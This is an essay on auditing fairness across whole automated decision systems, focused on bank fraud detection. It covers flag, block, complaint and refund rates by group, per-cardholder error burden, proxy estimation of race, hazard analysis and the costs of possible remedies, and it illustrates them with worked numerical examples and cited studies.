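The Court favours explanations that show how different facts would have changed the outcome, but these are risky in fraud detection. If a bank tells a customer that it would have let the payment through at €900 instead of €1,000, a thief learns how much to take next time. Explaining a credit refusal is less risky, since an applicant who responds by paying off a debt becomes a safer borrower. Banks can therefore justify withholding exact thresholds far more easily than withholding the facts they relied on. A customer who hears that the bank blocked her account because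 of a login from another country can reply that she was on holiday, while a thief learns only what most thieves already assume.

British law protects secrecy more strongly, letting organisations withhold personal data and explanations where disclosure would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. An innocent customer cannot easily judge whether disclosure would do so. An independent authority can examine the material instead, as the Independent Monitoring Authority did with the benefits model, but the public then has to trust its conclusions.

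Even a customer with a strong case may find that challenging a decision is a greater burden than the decision itself. CK won her case against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, but in February 2025 the courts were still deciding what the firm had to tell her. Over that time, the phone contract would have cost her about €640.

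## How to audit the whole decision system

CK had to go to court to find out how a firm had reached one decision about her, and the answer still wouldn't tell her whether the firm treated people like her worse than others. To find that out, an audit must compare groups of customers and track what happens to them after the model scores them, including checks, blocks and the handling of their complaints.

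### The rates to measure

For each group, an auditor would need the following.

| Stage | What to measure | Records needed | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Share of genuine payments flagged | Scores, thresholds and reliable labels | The truth about payments the bank blocked |
| Cleared | Share of wrong flags cleared, and how quickly | A log of every check and its result | Why a check failed, such as the lack of a phone |
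| Blocked | Share of genuine payments blocked, and for how long | Start and end of each block | Blocks that are still open |
| Complained | Share of wrongly blocked customers who complained | A list of wrongful blocks, matched to complaints | Everyone who gave up |
| Put right | Share who got money or access back, and how quickly | Decisions on complaints, and dates of repayment | Losses suffered elsewhere |
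| Missed | Share of stolen money the bank failed to stop | Fraud reports, with amounts | Thefts that nobody reported |
| Not refunded | Share of that money the customer never got back | Refund decisions | Claims that fell outside the refund rules |

Few organisations have a list of wrongful blocks, and few can sort their records by ethnicity or disability.

The chain formula had a single term for putting mistakes right. If the bank corrects a block only after a complaint, that term has two parts:

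P(put right | blocked, g) = P(complains | blocked, g) × P(complaint succeeds | complains, g)

The invented bank wrongly blocked 240 payments in each group, then corrected 180 in group A and 120 in group B. Suppose customers complained about 225 of the blocks in A and 150 in B, and the bank upheld 80% of the complaints from each group. The complaints desk then treats both groups the same, and the whole gap at this stage comes from the difference in how often customers complained.

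There is good evidence that victims in some areas are less likely to complain than those in others. Raval (2020), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, used law enforcement actions to compare companies' victims with the people who had complained about them, and found much lower complaint rates in heavily minority areas. A bank that discovers a batch of wrongful blocks could likewise compare the wrongly blocked customers with those who complained. Complaints per resident are a poor substitute. The CFPB's *Consumer Complaint Submission Patterns Vary by Demographic Characteristics of Census Tract* reports that residents of poorer and mostly Black and Hispanic areas complained more often about credit reports, while those of richer, mostly white areas complained more about taking out loans. Such figures depend on both how often things go wrong and how often people object.

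What customers put in their complaints also matters. *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025) examined nearly two million complaints to the CFPB. The average successful complaint brought $1,470. People with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents, and firms responded better to them. A bank could narrow this gap by asking every complainant the same questions and looking up the documents it already holds.

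The auditor should report the median waiting time and the waiting times of the slowest tenth of cases, and count the cases still open. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Older Americans and Veterans Wait Longer for Financial Justice* reports on delays in the CFPB's complaint data, where the gaps in waiting time were widest for older people in poor areas.

The last two rows of the table multiply in the same way as the chain for false alerts:

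share of attempted fraud that customers lose = (1 − share of the money stopped) × (1 − share of the rest refunded)

If a bank stops 80% of the money thieves try to take from group A and refunds 90% of the rest, A's customers lose 2% of the total. If it stops 70% for group B and refunds 60% of the rest, B's customers lose 12%, six times the share. An audit of the model alone would show only the difference between 80% and 70%.

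### An audit of seven stages

Outside fraud detection, auditors have already followed people through a whole decision system. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits a job-matching service run by Barcelona's city council. Staff turn an employer's vacancy into search terms, run them through purchased software, and shortlist candidates from the results. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022.

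Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, staff shortlisted 7.43% of the women and 9.45% of the men. For full-time jobs, they shortlisted 9.00% of the women and 11.87% of the men. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this group is 15.6% of the city's labour force. Older people might have been excluded from the process, or somebody might have removed them from the dataset.

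The agency did not record the search terms, the candidates the software left out, or staff members' reasons for rejecting someone. It also did not systematically collect employers' decisions, so the reassuring hiring figure is less reliable than the worrying shortlisting figures. The vendor withheld how its software matched and ranked people. As a result, Galdón-Clavell could locate gaps but could not say whether the candidates, the software or the staff had caused them. Splitting the results by salary, hours and age revealed most of the gaps, which is a reason to do so at every stage as well as to add more stages to the audit.

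Auditors can test a decision system even when the vendor keeps its model secret. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) tested a content-moderation system for unequal treatment of language groups at three stages. It used only logged decisions, labels and the data fed into a later stage, not the model's weights or training data. A bank that buys its fraud scores holds most of the equivalent records itself.

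### People the records leave out

Records can also omit the customers a system serves worst. In *Operationalizing Critical Data Approaches in Fraud Detection in Latin America*, Moritz and Kennedy (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners about two fraud products, one for checking identities and one for scoring payments, that a large multinational had built mainly on North American patterns. Colleagues kept saying that a product "doesn't work in Brazil", although its accuracy figures looked strong.

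The interviews suggest several reasons. At launch, the model rated nearly every internet address in Latin America as high-risk, an error the company soon fixed. A global model also raised the scores of people connecting from Brazil because fraud is more common there, even if the person had used the same connection many times. One client served very poor customers in the city of Fortaleza, who often changed SIM cards, seldom had a regular email address and often had misspelled names on file. The identity product could find only 5% of them.

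Suppose the client had 1,000 customers and the product could find only 50 of them. A test of its accuracy on those 50 might give an excellent result and provide no information about the other 950. The first rate to measure may therefore be the share of each group for whom the system has enough data to produce a meaningful score.

Moritz and Kennedy recommend working with local data providers, setting separate performance standards for each region, and letting regional teams change a global model. They also found that clients often returned incomplete information about which flagged cases were fraud, so the vendor could not retrain its models properly. Mastercard paid for the research and employed one of the researchers. The interviewees were all staff, and no customer took part. The findings are credible partly because they are unflattering, but they are a company's view of its customers'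 problems.

### Errors per payment and errors per person

Fraud teams normally evaluate decisions payment by payment, but the effects add up for each cardholder. Kamalaruban and colleagues propose also evaluating fairness per cardholder, for example over the last 100 transactions, and weighting errors by their context. Their audit of card fraud models measured fairness only per payment, and they leave open how to choose the weights.

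In its simplest form, a cardholder's burden could be

burden = sum of w(i) × e(i) over the last 100 genuine payments

where e(i) is 1 if the bank wrongly blocked payment i and 0 if not, and w(i) is how much the block mattered. Take two groups of 1,000 cardholders and count a blocked payment for essentials, such as food or medicine, as five times as bad as any other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
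| Genuine payments | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongly blocked | 300 | 300 |
| False positive rate per payment | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Cardholders affected | 300, once each | 30, ten times each |
| Wrongly blocked payments for essentials | 60 | 180 |
| Total burden | 540 | 1,020 |
| Average burden per affected cardholder | 1.8 | 34 |

The two groups have the same error rate per payment and the same average number of errors per cardholder. But 30 people in group B cannot rely on their cards, while nobody in group A has had more than one error. The weight of five is arbitrary. With a weight of two, B's total burden would be 1.3 times A's instead of 1.9 times, and no weight above one would reverse the gap. A bank could estimate the weights by asking customers, and use merchant codes to guess what they were buying, though some guesses would be wrong because supermarkets also sell televisions.

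Counting errors per person can also reveal a problem without any data on protected characteristics. If errors fell at random on 0.3% of payments, only about 14 cardholders in a million would experience five or more in 100 payments. A bank that finds thousands of such people knows that something about them keeps triggering its model, and can investigate what it is.

A busy shopper reaches 100 transactions in a month and a pensioner perhaps in a year, so the bank should also count errors over a fixed period. Kamalaruban and colleagues note that several people may share one account. The account holder's record then includes errors that affected someone else.

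Simulation is one way to try out such measures. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) treats card checks as a sequence of decisions in which the program tracks the company's fraud rate and its customers' satisfaction. It compares fairness by the customer's continent. The customers are simulated, so their satisfaction is an assumption.

### What the frameworks make an organisation do

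Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 310 articles and traced unfairness to four sources: the technology, the information it uses, the interaction between people and technology, and the wider environment. They advise organisations to measure the outcomes of the whole system rather than rely on rules about its parts. They also doubt that having a person sign off decisions is enough, because the software shapes what that person notices.

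Dolata and colleagues' most practical suggestion is a diagram of feedback loops. The analyst draws an arrow from each factor to the next and marks it with a plus if more of the first leads to more of the second. The benefit agency whose unequal checks seemed to justify themselves every year would appear as a closed circle of pluses. Beyond this, the paper offers an agenda for researchers but no procedure for organisations to follow.

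*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) adapts a procedure from safety engineering. The organisation first draws its process, including every actor and decision point. Analysts then mark each place where unfairness could arise, rate its impact and likelihood, and propose a change to the process. At the invented bank, the check that requires an app would be a high-impact hazard. Its likelihood would be "systemic", the top rating, because it is part of the bank's procedure. The method's grid classes that combination as a critical risk, and the remedy would be a way to verify payments without the app.

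The researchers tried the method on recruitment at a manufacturing company and a university school, not on fraud. They found 15 hazards at the company, affecting about 27% of the steps in its process, and 14 at the school, affecting about 17%. The three human-resources staff who took part found most of the hazards realistic but were more selective about the remedies. The company's director agreed that the layout of a CV could sway reviewers, but rejected a standard application form as too impersonal. At the school, staff pointed out that somebody was already responsible for overseeing professorial appointments, a safeguard the analysts had missed.

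Two analysts had first worked separately, and the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. At the company, one found 9 hazards and the other 13, with 7 in common. If every hazard was equally easy to find and the analysts were independent, the total would be about 9 × 13 / 7, or 17. The same calculation for the school (9, 11 and 6) also gives about 17. That would leave two or three hazards undiscovered in each place, and probably more, since both analysts would tend to notice the obvious ones.

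The study's main limitation is that nobody put the remedies into practice, so there is no evidence that they make decisions fairer. The researchers also did not calibrate the risk ratings or consult any job applicants. A bank could sensibly use hazard analysis to decide where to look, then use the rates in the first table to check whether a hazard is causing harm.

### Estimating the group

Many organisations do not know which group a customer belongs to. American lenders generally may not collect data on race except for mortgages, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. Auditors often estimate race from names and addresses, as researchers did in a study of American tax audits.

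Estimated groups are mixtures, which tends to hide gaps. Suppose a bank wrongly blocks 2% of minority customers and 1% of the majority. Of the people whom the estimate labels as minority, 70% really are, and so are 5% of those it labels as majority. The auditor will measure

0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 1% = 1.70% for the first group, and

0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.05% for the second.

The measured gap is 0.65 percentage points, but the true gap is 1. This calculation assumes that mislabelled people have the same experience as others of their race. In practice they may not, because the labelling errors depend on where people live. Xin and colleagues compared estimated with self-reported race in car insurance data from North Carolina and found that estimation could shrink or inflate the measured gap.

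*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found that audit results were sensitive to the cut-off at which the auditor assigns a person to a group. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxies alone can generally establish only a range for the size of a gap. McCartan, Fisher and Goldin (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, developed a correction that cut the error by up to 84% in a test on political party registration. The correction assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Fraud checks may break that assumption, because identity software matches names, and names that officials often misspell will fail more often.

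Banks know their customers' ages, so they can begin with age. For ethnicity or disability, an independent body could ask a random sample of customers and link their answers to the bank's records without showing the bank any individual's answers.

### Small numbers, outside harm and secrecy

Each stage leaves fewer cases to compare. Of group B's 200,000 genuine payments, 600 reach a check and 150 reach the complaints desk. An 80% success rate among 150 complaints has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, and for a subgroup with 15 complaints the margin is about 20. Barcelona's data had the same weakness. Only 285 pairings involved people who recorded their gender as non-binary or other, and about 10 led to a shortlisting, compared with the 34 expected at the men's rate. That gap is too large to be explained by chance. None of the 285 reached an employer, but this is weak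 evidence, because only one or two would have done so even at the rate for Spanish candidates. Auditors can pool several years of data or, when there are only 15 cases, read every file.

Some harm doesn't appear in the firm's records. A bank doesn't see the late fee a landlord charged, or the account another bank refused to open because of a shared fraud marker. It could telephone a random sample of wrongly blocked customers a month later and ask about such harm. Only a regulator, or a body such as Cifas, could follow a person from one firm to the next.

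Fraudsters might also read a published audit. Detection rates are the most sensitive part, since a thief who knew which customers a bank protects worst would target them. Wrongful blocking rates, waiting times and complaint success rates would help fraudsters much less, so a firm can publish those and show the detection rates only to its regulator.

### Where does the system end?

Critics can object that "the whole system" has no boundary. The bank depends on phone networks, which depend on regulators, and an audit that had to include everything would never finish or prove anything. Experience with hazard analysis partly supports this objection. After the analysts had mapped the school's process as 58 activities, staff mentioned informal arrangements in the "messy world around these processes" that the map omitted.

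An auditor can define the boundary by the customer's problem. An audit of false alerts can start when the bank flags a payment and stop when the customer has the money and access back. This covers a finite set of dated events, and the auditor can state where the audit starts and stops, as Selbst and colleagues ask.

An auditor can also sometimes show that missing data from one stage would not change the conclusion. The invented bank blocks genuine payments from group B at four times A's rate. Suppose the auditor has no complaints data for A. Even if the bank corrected none of A's blocks, B would still suffer more lasting harm as long as more than a quarter of B's blocks were never corrected.

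An auditor can also test the whole system directly, without access to the model. They could recruit volunteers from each group, have them make genuine but unusual payments, and time how long each payment takes to go through.

The objection still holds for causes, because an audit can show that one group fares worse by the end without showing why, as in Barcelona. Results also go out of date. The gap in shortlisting between men and women there fell from 6.5 points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while shortlisting rates for both roughly halved.

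### Model, threshold, staff or appeals

Once the auditor has found a gap, the organisation must decide where to spend money to reduce it. Suppose the invented bank's figures cover one month, so 1,440 genuine payments a year from group B end in lasting harm. The costs and effects below are assumptions.

| Change | Assumed monthly effect in group B | Lasting harms avoided a year | Cost a year | Cost per harm avoided |
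|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model each year | A quarter fewer wrong flags | 360 | €200,000 | €556 |
| Raise B's threshold | A quarter fewer wrong flags, and 15 more missed frauds of €190 | 360 | €34,200 | €95 |
| Telephone everyone the app fails to clear | 390 calls at €8, which clear three quarters of the honest customers | 1,080 | €37,440 | €35 |
| Contact blocked customers who have not complained | 240 contacts at €10, which put right 80% of the wrongful blocks | 864 | €28,800 | €33 |

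The later changes are cheaper because the model treats the groups alike and the gap arises afterwards, and because fewer cases reach the later stages. Retraining would match the telephone calls on cost per harm avoided only if it cost less than about €12,500 a year. The figures also understate the benefit of the calls, which prevent blocks that the last option only reverses. But if thieves got past one call in ten, the cost per harm avoided would rise to about €66. Raising the threshold is cheap for the bank only if customers bear the extra fraud losses, and the €95 figure assumes that the bank refunds them.

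The ranking depends on the facts. At the UK benefits department, the largest known gap arises when the model refers a request, so better review would not prevent any referrals.

There is little evidence from real organisations on any of the four options. Amsterdam spent about half a million euros on a model it then abandoned, but one failure does not show what retraining usually achieves. Meursault and colleagues estimated the cost of a lower threshold for poorer neighbourhoods, but in a simulation of lending rather than fraud detection.

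*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that reviewing the 5% of hiring decisions with the highest estimated bias found 55% of the harmed candidates, against 6% for a random 5%. Reviewers would therefore find about nine times as many harmed candidates per hour. But if the same estimate of bias helped to define who counted as harmed, the comparison favours the method. Staffing can also change who faces scrutiny. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) notes that between 2010 and 2019 the IRS lost 25% to 40% of the examiners who conduct in-person audits, which it uses more for people with higher incomes.

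*The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* found that when the CFPB scrutinised how firms answered complaints, customers got more money back, but better-off customers gained most. Improving an appeals process that customers must find and use themselves may therefore help everyone and still widen the gap between richer and poorer customers. Contacting customers before they complain should avoid this, though nobody seems to have tested it on wrongly blocked accounts.

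A bank could cheaply test whether contacting blocked customers the next day helps them get their money back. It would contact a random half, leave the other half to the usual process, and compare how many in each group had their money back after a month.
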